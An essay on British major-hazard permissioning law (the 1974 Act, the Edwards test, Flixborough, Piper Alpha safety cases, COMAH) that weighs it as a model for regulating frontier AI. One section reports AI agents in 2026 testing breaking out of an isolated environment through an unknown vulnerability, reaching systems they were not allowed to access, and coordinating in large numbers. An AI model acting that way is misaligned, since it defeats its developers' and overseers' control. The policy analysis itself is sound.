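# British major-hazard permissioning regimes as a template for regulating frontier AI

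## General safety duties, and why some hazards need permission

British law on safety at work places a general duty on every employer, from a bakery to an oil company, to protect its workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The employer must be able to defend what it did if something goes wrong, but most, like the bakery, don't need a safety regulator's permission to open. The law is stricter about a short list of activities in which one failure could kill a great many people, such as running a nuclear reactor, an offshore oil platform or a large chemical works. The operator must also set out its safety arrangements in writing, and a regulator must license, accept or examine them before the work may start or continue. Regulators call these stricter rules permissioning regimes.

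Some people now want Britain to regulate the most capable AI models as it does major hazards, and to leave ordinary AI under lighter duties. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the general duties already do, and why Parliament and the regulators decided that a few industries needed more.

### The 1974 Act

Before 1974 Parliament legislated on safety one industry at a time, often in response to a particular accident. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review these laws. The committee reported in 1972. It counted nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them, and its main complaint was that there was too much law. Detailed rules went out of date, missed new processes, and left whole sectors, such as schools and hospitals, largely uncovered. They also encouraged managers to think of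 safety as the inspector's job. Robens wanted the people who create risks to take the main responsibility for them, under one statute and one enforcing authority.

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places general safety duties on employers. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business in a way that does not expose other people to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. Because these duties concern risk, a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over poorly maintained cooling towers, although the prosecution had not proved that any passer-by had breathed in legionella bacteria from them.

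Inspectors can also act without going to court. Under section 21, they can issue an improvement notice, which requires an employer to fix a breach of the law by a stated date. Under section 22, they can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity they believe carries a risk of serious personal injury. A prohibition notice can take effect at once, and the inspector need not show that anyone has broken the law. Failing to comply with either notice is a crime.

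Section 40 departs from the usual rule that the prosecution must prove every part of a criminal offence. Once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In February 1975 the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to put this burden back on the prosecution. The employment minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered, as part of their duty, what precautions were practicable (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). An employer that has done this thinking can show it to a court. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held in Davies v Health and Safety Executive that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer is the one who knows how it runs its operation and what else it could have done.

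### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase is older than the Act, and its meaning comes from a mining case against the same National Coal Board. A stretch of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 appeared to impose an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. But according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, the owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable.

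Lord Justice Asquith explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) how a mine owner could show that precautions were not reasonably practicable. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the precautions would require. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

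The Edwards test is deliberately weighted towards safety. Suppose a machine guard costs £10,000 and would prevent harm worth £8,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not require the guard, but the Edwards test would, because £10,000 is not grossly more than £8,000. The courts have never set a ratio at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate, though Lord Justice Tucker added in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

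Engineers call the test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats this phrase and the statutory one as interchangeable, except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory words. It is somewhat awkward to take the test used in Edwards to decide whether a widow should have compensation and use it to decide whether a company is guilty. As Elliott and Appleby observe in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, Edwards was a civil claim from before the Act, while breach of the Act's duties is a crime.

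The general duties seem to have served ordinary workplaces well. Elliott and Appleby report that more than 650 people a year died at work when the Act became law, and fewer than 200 when they were writing. They allow that other social and economic trends may have contributed, and the large decline of coal mining and heavy industry over those decades must have. Most of these deaths came from falls, vehicles, machinery and other accidents that happen often and kill one or two people at a time. A reduction in such deaths is weak evidence about the risk of an explosion that might happen once in fifty years.

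### Flixborough

The bill that became the 1974 Act was still before Parliament when Nypro's chemical works at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, blew up. The plant made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed under pressure through a row of six reactors. In spring 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed it, and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe to keep production going. No qualified engineer designed the bypass properly, and the workshop's only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded. It was a Saturday, so the offices were not full as they would have been on a working weekday, but the blast killed 28 people on the site and damaged well over a thousand houses around it.

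The general duties, had they been in force, would certainly have made the bypass unlawful. A court would have had little trouble deciding whether Nypro could reasonably have hired an engineer to check a pipe, but it would have done so only after the explosion. An inspector could in principle have issued a prohibition notice earlier, but would have needed to know how much cyclohexane the site held and that somebody had altered the plant. A general duty to be careful gives a company no reason to report either.

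A firm can learn from accidents that a staircase is dangerous, but a plant that could flatten a village may run for decades without trouble even if it is not safe enough. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the chance of twenty years without one is about 98%. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000, it is about 99.98%. Twenty years without a disaster is therefore almost no help in distinguishing the two plants, although one is a hundred times more dangerous. Neither the operator nor the inspector can make the Edwards computation from the accident record. Somebody has to work out how the plant could fail and estimate how likely that is, and usually only the operator's staff know enough to begin.

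At the end of 1974 the new Health and Safety Commission, which then set policy for HSE, appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to consider sites like this. The committee published three reports between 1976 and 1984. Its approach was to find the dangerous sites, control them, and limit the damage if control failed. Operators holding more than stated quantities of dangerous substances would have to notify HSE. Operators of the sites with the greatest potential for harm would have to survey their hazards and explain in writing how they managed them, and planners would have to consider how close to the sites people could live. Regulations on notification followed in 1982. Rules on written safety reports followed in 1984. They also implemented a European directive, and were forerunners of the present COMAH regulations on chemical sites.

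### Permission and its forms

Under section 40, a prosecuted employer may have to prove to a court that it could not reasonably have done more to meet its general duties. Under a permissioning regime, the operator has to make much the same argument to a regulator before the hazardous activity starts, and the regulator can deny it the right to operate if the argument is weak. The general duties continue to apply. A licensed nuclear operator is still an employer under sections 2 and 3, and its licence does not excuse a failure to take a reasonable precaution.

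HSE uses "permissioning regime" to mean one in which an operator may start or continue a hazardous activity only after it has set out its safety arrangements and the regulator has examined, accepted or licensed them. These regimes grew up separately, usually after a disaster or with a new technology, and for a long time no single government document explained when permission was justified. In 2000 the Commission published a discussion document on regulating higher hazards, followed by a draft policy statement on permissioning regimes. Vic Coleman, who led the review at HSE, told NEI Magazine that the draft responded in particular to calls for clearer reasons for imposing such regimes. The Commission adopted a final version after consultation (Brightmine, *HSC finalises permissioning principles for major risks*). The statement is only policy, however. No statute sets a general test for which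 hazards need permission, and Parliament or ministers have decided case by case.

"Permission" covers arrangements of different strength, of which a licence is the strongest. Without a licence the activity is illegal, and the regulator can attach conditions that last for the life of the site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear sites from HSE under the Energy Act 2013, uses licence conditions to set hold points. Under ONR's procedure, an operator may pass a hold point only with formal written consent. ONR can also direct an operator not to continue with an activity. Licence condition 22, one of the conditions that give ONR these powers, covers modifications to existing plant, the kind of work that went wrong at Flixborough.

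A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The operator writes it and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. Britain adopted this rule for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform. Acceptance means the regulator finds the argument adequate, but the operator remains responsible for safety.

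The regulator's role is weaker still for large chemical sites, which must submit a safety report. The regulator examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions. The operator of a new site must wait for those conclusions but doesn't need a certificate of approval, and an existing site can keep running during the examination. The regulator must prohibit operation if it finds the safety measures seriously deficient. So if a regulator is slow or short of staff, an unlicensed reactor stays shut while an established chemical works keeps running. A proposal to "require permission" for AI leaves this choice open unless it specifies the form of permission.

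The main activities that need permission of some kind in Great Britain are these:

| Activity | What the operator needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations | Site licence with conditions | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Offshore oil and gas installations | Accepted safety case | HSE, with the offshore environmental regulator |
| Gas transport through pipe networks | Accepted safety case | HSE |
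| Main-line railways | Safety certificate or authorisation | Office of Rail and Road |
| Making and storing explosives | Licence | HSE, the police or the local authority, depending on type and quantity |
| Large chemical sites | Examined safety report | HSE (or the nuclear regulator on nuclear sites), with the environment agencies |
| Work with the more dangerous genetically modified organisms | Consent | HSE, with environment ministers |

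HSE also licenses contractors who remove the more dangerous kinds of asbestos. Asbestos kills slowly, through disease, so Britain has never limited permissioning to activities that could cause a major accident.

### Frontier AI and the state of British law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts these models with conventional tools because they can serve many purposes and nobody yet knows their full potential. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work for hours or days on a task set by a person, with little further instruction. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that the length of cyber task that frontier models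 could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

The feared harms fall roughly into misuse and loss of control. On misuse, the committee cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who says rogue actors are interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. It also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and are hard to control after release. Loss of control means that an AI system evades human oversight, and small examples occurred in the summer of 2026. Narayan described agents that broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached real systems they were not supposed to access. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) had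 each reported incidents.

Narayan also gave reasons for calm, noting that all of the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. That is a fair point about how bad the incidents were, but a weaker argument against outside checks, since existing good practice would have prevented Flixborough too. The incidents do make it harder to copy the chemical industry's approach, because a rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would have come too late for all of them.

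AISI is the nearest thing Britain has to an inspectorate for these models, but it has none of an inspectorate's powers. The government founded it in 2023, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced systems with the developers' agreement, in many cases before release. Ahead of the 2024 election, Computer Weekly reported another Commons committee's concern that AISI had been unable to test some models before deployment, despite developers' voluntary promises at the Bletchley Park summit. In October 2026, Narayan announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that AISI had kept its access to models before release after weeks of work with the labs and the US government, and that it was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An inspector at a chemical works does not have to negotiate entry with the owner and a foreign government.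 The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Labour's 2024 manifesto committed it to binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. When an MP asked a year later whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that the government wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In November 2026 the Commons committee wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it listed include several things that a permissioning regime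 routinely supplies, such as safety evidence before release, independent verification of that evidence, and a power to stop. The committee also suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would be closer to section 3 of the 1974 Act.

Ministers' tone had hardened by then. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. For now that is only advice. His October statement to Parliament named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The government said it was considering how to strengthen that regime against AI risks, for instance through near-miss reporting. It then tabled a new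 clause, which Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even on that reading, the clause would not make developers wait for a regulator's consent. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

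## The offshore regime after Piper Alpha

The public inquiry into the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental, where 167 people died on 6 July 1988, led to Britain's offshore safety case rules. The regulations set out in some detail who must write the argument for safety, who checks it, and what happens when the plant changes. Anyone who proposes safety cases for AI has to settle the same questions.

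### The fire

Piper Alpha had two pumps for condensate, a liquid, mainly propane, that separates out of natural gas. One pump ran while the other stood by. On 6 July the crew had shut down the standby, pump A, for maintenance. They had also removed its pressure safety valve and covered the open pipe ends with blind flanges, metal discs that close off a pipe. That evening the running pump failed and would not restart (Marsh, 2023, *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak*), and the night shift turned to pump A.

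The workers who started the pump did not know that a valve was missing. Platforms use permits to work, signed forms that authorise a job and record which equipment is out of use. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found failings in both the permit system and the shift handover, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. When the pump came on, as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped through a flange that nobody had properly secured, and exploded. The inquiry considered this the most likely explanation but could not be certain. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that little physical evidence remained and that none of the platform's senior managers survived.

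A platform ought to survive the loss of 30 kg of fuel, but the explosion on Piper Alpha disabled the control room and the main power supply. The crew had switched the firefighting pumps from automatic to manual start because divers were working under the platform, and after the explosion nobody could start them, according to Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion*. Burning oil sent thick smoke over the accommodation block. After about 20 minutes, the fire burned through a riser, the section of pipe that brings a pipeline up from the seabed to the deck, and gas from the Tartan platform escaped and burned as a huge jet, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The other gas lines then failed one after another, and the flames rose to about 200 metres, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin.

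The neighbouring platforms went on producing after the first explosion. BTW Media notes that their managers controlled their own shutdown and that Piper's manager had no direct control over them. The gas already in the pipes probably mattered more than this failure of planning, though the failure is often described as the main scandal of the night. *Process Safety*, from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster primarily to the contents of the three high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform. Even if the other platforms had shut down immediately, that gas could still have reached the fire unless something closed the lines near Piper.

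Command on Piper itself also collapsed. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue, but neither helicopters nor boats could reach them, and smoke cut off the lifeboats. The platform's manager, who died, never organised an escape. Recovery teams later found 81 bodies in the block, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, mostly by climbing down ropes or jumping into the sea. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died.

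### What Lord Cullen found

The government set up the inquiry a week after the fire and published Cullen's report on 12 November 1990, when the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented it to the Commons (Hansard, 1990). Cullen called Occidental's attitude to major hazards "superficial" (*Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, The Independent, 1993) and found gross deficiencies in how it organised work. The company had not acted on warning signs in the months and years before the fire.

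The Department of Energy inspected Piper in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. Cullen found the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", and said they had missed clear-cut deficiencies that were easy to find, Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. The Department had been short of inspectors for years and had given them poor guidance. Cullen also questioned whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector on a short visit can check that the valves are in good order, but learns little from this about how the night shift finds out which valves are missing. If Cullen was right, hiring more inspectors to make the same kind of visit would not have been enough.

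The Department was also responsible for getting oil and gas out of the North Sea, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. The objection was an old one. A government committee under J. H. Burgoyne had considered who should police offshore safety, and in 1980 ministers accepted its majority's view that the Department should keep the job. Ten years later Cullen recommended taking it away. A speaker in the Commons debate of December 1990 described both conclusions as a matter of balance (Hansard 1990), which seems fair. The failed inspections don't prove that the Department went easy on oil companies to keep the oil flowing, because a regulator with no interest in production can also have poor guidance and too few inspectors. But they did make it hard to argue that closeness to the industry had produced better inspection, which was the best reason for leaving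 safety with the Department.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The first was that regulations should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Responsibility for safety moved to a new HSE division that dealt only with offshore work and had its own specialist inspectors (Barrell, 1992).

The other large change was from prescriptive rules to goal-setting ones. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment an operator must fit, while a goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the operator, much as the general duties of the 1974 Act do. Those duties already applied offshore in 1988, but the North Sea regime had no way to make an operator show, before an accident, how it was meeting them.

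Cullen recommended no immediate requirement to fit subsea isolation valves, which close a pipeline on the seabed, below any fire on the platform, even though pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Operators were instead to show in their safety cases that they had adequately provided against the hazards of their risers and pipelines, as the employment minister Eric Forth explained to MPs in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*. A long, high-pressure line holds far more gas than a short, low-pressure one, so a valve that would save lives on the first might do little on the second. Cullen also thought it neither necessary nor practicable to impose one standard permit-to-work system on the whole industry.

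Supporters of goal-setting say it keeps responsibility with those who create the risk and leaves room for new technical solutions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* gives both reasons. But goal-setting also makes compliance a matter of judgement. An inspector can see whether a platform has a valve, but deciding whether there is "adequate provision" takes an engineer who understands that particular pipeline, and the regulator has to employ enough such engineers.

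### Three sets of regulations

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* mostly came into force on 31 May 1993. They made it a crime to operate an installation without a safety case accepted by HSE, and a separate crime to depart from an accepted case. Unlike new platforms, those already working could run without an accepted case until November 1995, which gave them up to two and a half years under the new law.

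Revised safety case regulations, made in 2005, took effect in April 2006. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued a month earlier, lists the changes. The operator of a planned platform no longer had to submit a full safety case at the design stage, only an earlier and lighter notification. The regulations also dropped the explicit requirement for quantified risk assessment, which means calculating how likely accidents are and how many people they would kill. The safety case no longer had to demonstrate that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, but instead had to demonstrate compliance with the relevant law on major accident risks. HSE said that this did not lower the standard, because that law includes the 1974 Act. HSE still expects quantified assessment where it helps, but the regime has operated without a general requirement for it for twenty years.

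The present rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. They added environmental protection and made HSE and the Secretary of State joint regulators of oil and gas installations, working together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. OPRED, the environmental regulator inside the energy department, does the minister's share. A successor of the department that lost responsibility for offshore safety in 1990 therefore has a limited role in it again. The 2005 rules still apply in internal waters, such as estuaries.

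Since 6 April 2026 the 2015 Regulations have also covered offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production, with HSE as the sole regulator. Ministers amended the definitions and a few deadlines rather than create a new permissioning regime, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. This was possible because little in the regulations is specific to oil, though they do depend on there being a fixed or floating structure with an identifiable owner or operator.

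### Getting a safety case accepted

The process begins at the design stage, when the operator of a planned production platform must send the regulator a design notification early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. The regulator cannot reject the design at this point, but it can warn the operator that it may find a flaw in the design again when it assesses the safety case, by which time correcting it could mean altering steelwork already built.

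The law calls the person responsible for the safety case the duty holder. For an installation that produces or pipes petroleum, the duty holder is the operator, who must submit the case at least six months before operation starts. For any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, the duty holder is the owner, who must submit the case at least three months before moving it into place to work. The regulator may shorten either period.

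The 2015 Regulations define the start of production as the moment when petroleum can first reach the platform, whether through a pipeline or through drilling that may release it from under the seabed, regardless of when oil is first sold. An AI rule built on the same principle would apply from when a model could first do serious harm. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that this can be well before release.

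Regulation 16 requires the duty holder to demonstrate that its management system is good enough to keep it within the law and its contractors under control, and that it is audited by people independent enough to be objective. The duty holder must also identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and show that it has taken or will take suitable measures.

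HSE's assessment principles describe what makes a demonstration convincing. The duty holder should consider combinations of failures, such as a gas release followed by a failure to isolate the leaking equipment. It should explain its choice of method and say how uncertain the results are. HSE warns in particular against using a calculation to justify leaving out a safety measure that engineering judgement or good practice would favour.

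According to the principles, offshore companies have typically treated a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death as the most that any worker should face, or about a 3% chance of death over a thirty-year career. The courts have never fixed a ratio for gross disproportion, but these companies have typically been willing to spend around £6 million on precautions to prevent one death, six times the value HSE then put on a life. HSE called six the minimum multiple offshore, partly because one accident can kill so many people, and said that a very novel design might need a higher one.

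The regulator then has a timetable of its own, which the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out by day number:

| Days after submission | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2–15 | Initial review; a case with little prospect of acceptance goes back to the duty holder |
| 16–30 | Specialist assessors confirm which parts of the case each will examine |
| From 16 | Specialists read the case and raise "assessment issues", which the duty holder must answer |
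| 81–85 (production: 171–175) | The assessment manager draws the findings together into a recommendation |
| 86–90 (production: 176–180) | A separate decision maker accepts the case or refuses it |

The ninety-day column also applies to revised cases after a material change. There are separate written procedures for disagreements between specialists and for finely balanced decisions. If the duty holder's answers are late or poor, the regulator can ask it to agree to a later date. If the six months run out without a decision, the duty holder still has to wait, because delay does not count as permission.

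### What acceptance does

Acceptance of a safety case does not certify that the platform is safe. The assessors work mainly from documents, some of which describe equipment not yet installed. An operator that killed somebody could not rely on the acceptance letter alone as a defence, because the general duties still apply.

Regulation 28 requires the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements in its accepted case wherever they may affect people's safety or the environment, and failure to do so is a crime. In effect, the company writes its own rules, which bind it once the regulator accepts them. For example, if an operator writes in its case that no pump will restart until the shift supervisor has checked every open permit, an inspector can enforce that commitment even though no regulation mentions it. The law allows an exception where following the procedure would have been worse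 for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case.

This gives a company a reason to promise little. The regulator has to counter this at the assessment stage, when it can refuse a case that commits the operator to too little. That is difficult because the operator knows its own plant better than the assessors do. An operator may also fail to follow good procedures once it has written them. HSE (2025) listed failure to comply with the safety case among the problems it saw offshore, particularly on installations late in their lives.

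The regulator keeps several powers after acceptance. It can direct the duty holder to revise the safety case, giving reasons and allowing at least 28 days. If the revisions aren't good enough, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation by notifying the duty holder that the measures proposed in a safety case are insufficient. A duty holder whose own activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must bring the risk back down, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

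If a change to an installation is "material", the regulator must decide again whether to accept its safety case. Moving a production platform to a new location is always material. Drilling or altering a well is never treated as material, but the well's operator must notify the regulator, usually 21 days ahead, and may not start if the regulator objects. For other changes, the test in HSE's guidance is whether the change alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. Both physical changes and changes in how a company manages its operations can count. The duty holder makes the initial judgement, which can be difficult. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the industry's trade association, OEUK, grades examples on a scale from "yes" through "possible" to "no".

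If the change is material, the duty holder must mark up its proposed revisions and normally submit them at least three months before the change. It may not make the change until the regulator has accepted them. Three months is a modest wait for a platform that may stand for decades, but it would be very long for an AI developer that changes its models every few weeks, unless most of those changes did not count as material.

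The duty holder must thoroughly review the whole safety case within five years of its first acceptance and at least every five years after that, because small changes can add up and knowledge improves even when the plant stays the same. It must send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. The regulator does not need to accept the review, and the installation keeps running during it. The regulator can also order a review at any time.

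### Independent verification

A safety case can describe a fire pump that no longer works, so the regulations require the duty holder to identify the installation's safety and environmental-critical elements and have someone independent check them. These are the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and the parts meant to prevent one or limit its effects. The definition expressly includes computer programs.

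The duty holder writes a performance standard for each element, stating what it must do. The Institute of Corrosion's presentation *SECEs Its time for a rethink* (2023) describes the sequence as identifying the hazards, identifying the measures against them, specifying what each measure must achieve, and then continually checking that it does. Offshore engineers commonly write the standard under five headings: functionality (what the element must do), availability (how much of the time it must be ready), reliability (how likely it is to work when called on), survivability (what it must withstand during the accident) and interaction (which other systems it depends on). The fire pumps on Piper were sound machines but failed on several of these, because they were not ready when the explosion came and depended on controls that did not survive it.

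The duty holder's own tests and maintenance are called assurance. Verification is an outsider's check on them, as Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) explains. The verifier must examine the critical elements, test them where appropriate, and look at designs and work in progress. The duty holder must set up the verification scheme for a production platform before completing the platform's design. The verifier must be competent, must not examine anything for which it has had responsibility, and must be far enough removed from the management responsible for the equipment to stay objective. These requirements do not specify who pays the verifier. The duty holder selects the verifier and must describe its selection criteria.

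The verifier reports to the duty holder and has no power to stop the platform. According to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the verifier has no duties of its own under the regulations. If the verification scheme is ineffective, the duty holder commits the offence.

Verification creates written evidence, which makes it a stronger check than it may appear. The duty holder must record any reservation the verifier has about the scheme or the list of critical elements, as well as what it did about each of the verifier's reports, and must keep these records available to HSE. An operator that ignored a written warning about a valve would find it very hard to persuade a court that it had done everything reasonably practicable. HSE also does not have to inspect every valve in the North Sea, because its inspectors can examine whether the checking works and sample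 the results.

Verification has had a mixed record. HSE reviewed it between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that it was not delivering the expected benefits, which led the industry to write new guidance. In 2025 HSE still found that verifiers often confirmed only that the operator had carried out its own checks, without establishing that the equipment was in good condition. It also found that operators sometimes failed to tell verifiers about critical faults. The legal definition of independence prevents verifiers from checking their own work, but it does not ensure that they look beyond the operator's checks or stop operators from preferring verifiers who don't.

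### A gas leak, from hazard to modification

Suppose an operator is building a platform that will receive gas by pipeline from a neighbouring field. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the 2015 Regulations.

The operator's engineers identify a leak from the incoming gas pipework as a major-accident hazard and estimate that a serious leak would release 20 kg of gas a second. HSE prefers measures that remove a hazard to those that deal with its consequences, so the engineers first redesign the pipework with fewer joints. They also choose corrosion-resistant materials to make a leak less likely. If one happens, gas detectors will raise the alarm, and an emergency shutdown valve on the riser will then cut off the supply. If the gas ignites, fire walls will protect a refuge where the crew can wait or prepare to leave.

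The shutdown valve is plainly a critical element, and its performance standard might read like this:

| Heading | What the valve must do |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Close fully within 30 seconds of the detectors' signal |
| Availability | Be in service whenever there is gas in the pipeline |
| Reliability | Close on at least 99 of every 100 demands |
| Survivability | Close, and stay closed, after an explosion and during a fire |
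| Interaction | Close by itself if it loses power or its control signal |

If gas flows at 20 kg a second, a valve that takes 30 seconds to close lets through 600 kg, twenty times the amount in the first leak on Piper Alpha. Engineers design the fire walls and the refuge to cope with that gas plus the gas already on the platform's side of the valve.

The reliability figure determines how often the crew must test. Suppose a valve of this type seizes about once in 50 years and nobody notices until the next test. With annual testing, a seized valve goes undiscovered for six months on average, so it is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time, which just meets the standard. Testing every two years would save money and reduce lost production, but would double the time out of action to 2%. If serious leaks happened once in 100 years, a valve tested annually would fail to stop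 one about once in 10,000 years. This calculation assumes that leaks and valve failures are unrelated. An explosion that wrecked the valve's controls would break that assumption, so the standard has to cover survivability too.

The verifier comments on the list of critical elements, checks that the valve's design meets the standard, and watches it being installed. The operator submits its safety case, answers the specialists' questions, and starts the gas flowing after the case is accepted.

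Three years later the verifier attends a test and times the valve at 42 seconds. The operator's records show 28 seconds every year. The technicians had been starting the stopwatch when the valve began to move, which left out the delay between the detectors' signal and the movement. A verifier who only read the records would have passed the valve. The extra 12 seconds would let through another 240 kg of gas, which the fire walls were not designed for. The verifier reports the failure and recommends a repair. The operator has to act and record what it did, and it must be able to show that the risk is under control if it keeps importing gas in the meantime.

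Some years after the repair, the operator wants to connect a second field, which would raise the pressure in the pipeline by half. Gas escapes through a given hole at a rate roughly proportional to the pressure, so the same leak would release 30 kg a second, and 900 kg before the valve closed. The operator needs the regulator's agreement for this change, because the regulator accepted the original case on the basis that the walls could withstand the fire, and the new fire would be larger. Replacing the valve with an identical one would not have needed agreement.

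The operator decides to fit a faster valve that closes in 20 seconds, which brings the release back to 600 kg. It refers the change to the verifier for comment and sends the regulator a marked-up safety case at least three months ahead. The specialists concentrate on what is new, since their procedure does not require them to reassess what they have already accepted. They may well ask whether the pipework and the refuge can also cope with the higher pressure. The operator must not bring in the new gas until the regulator has accepted the revisions. After that, the crew and the verifier must test the valve against the 20-second limit.

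## How COMAH grades chemical sites

Every offshore production platform needs an accepted safety case, whatever its size. That rule would be hard to apply to chemicals on land, because swimming pools, waterworks and refineries all hold dangerous substances, but only a few of these sites could poison or burn a town. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) grade sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Most premises fall below the thresholds and have only the general duties. Sites above the first threshold have more duties, and those above the second must also send the regulator a safety report. Proposals to regulate a few AI models strictly and the rest lightly have much the same structure.

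### From Seveso to the 2015 Regulations

On Saturday 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at the ICMESA chemical works near Seveso, a town north of Milan. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and weedkillers. Workers had stopped a batch part-way for the weekend and left it hot, and a slow reaction heated it further until a safety disc burst. The cloud that escaped contained dioxin, a very poisonous compound that forms when this process gets too hot. The company neither sold nor stored dioxin. Nobody died that day, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities evacuated more than 700 residents, but began only about two weeks after the release, partly because the company had taken more than a week to tell officials about the dioxin.

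In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive, soon known as the Seveso directive, that required operators to tell the authorities what dangerous substances they held and how they controlled them. Britain implemented it through its 1984 rules on safety reports. Later that year a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1986 water from a warehouse fire near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine. European governments tightened the directive twice and replaced it in 1996 with Seveso II, which had stronger provisions on the environment, companies' safety management and planning near dangerous sites. Britain implemented most of it through the first COMAH Regulations, in 1999.

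The third directive, of 2012, mainly updated the list of dangerous substances to match a new international system for classifying chemicals. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* implemented it from 1 June 2015 and stayed in force after Britain left the European Union.

Several of these disasters shaped the list. The threshold is 1 kg for dioxins and 150 kg for methyl isocyanate. Some ammonium nitrate fertilisers have a lower-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes, but the threshold for reject material is 10 tonnes. Europe added the entry for reject material after a few hundred tonnes of it exploded in Toulouse in 2001, killing about 30 people.

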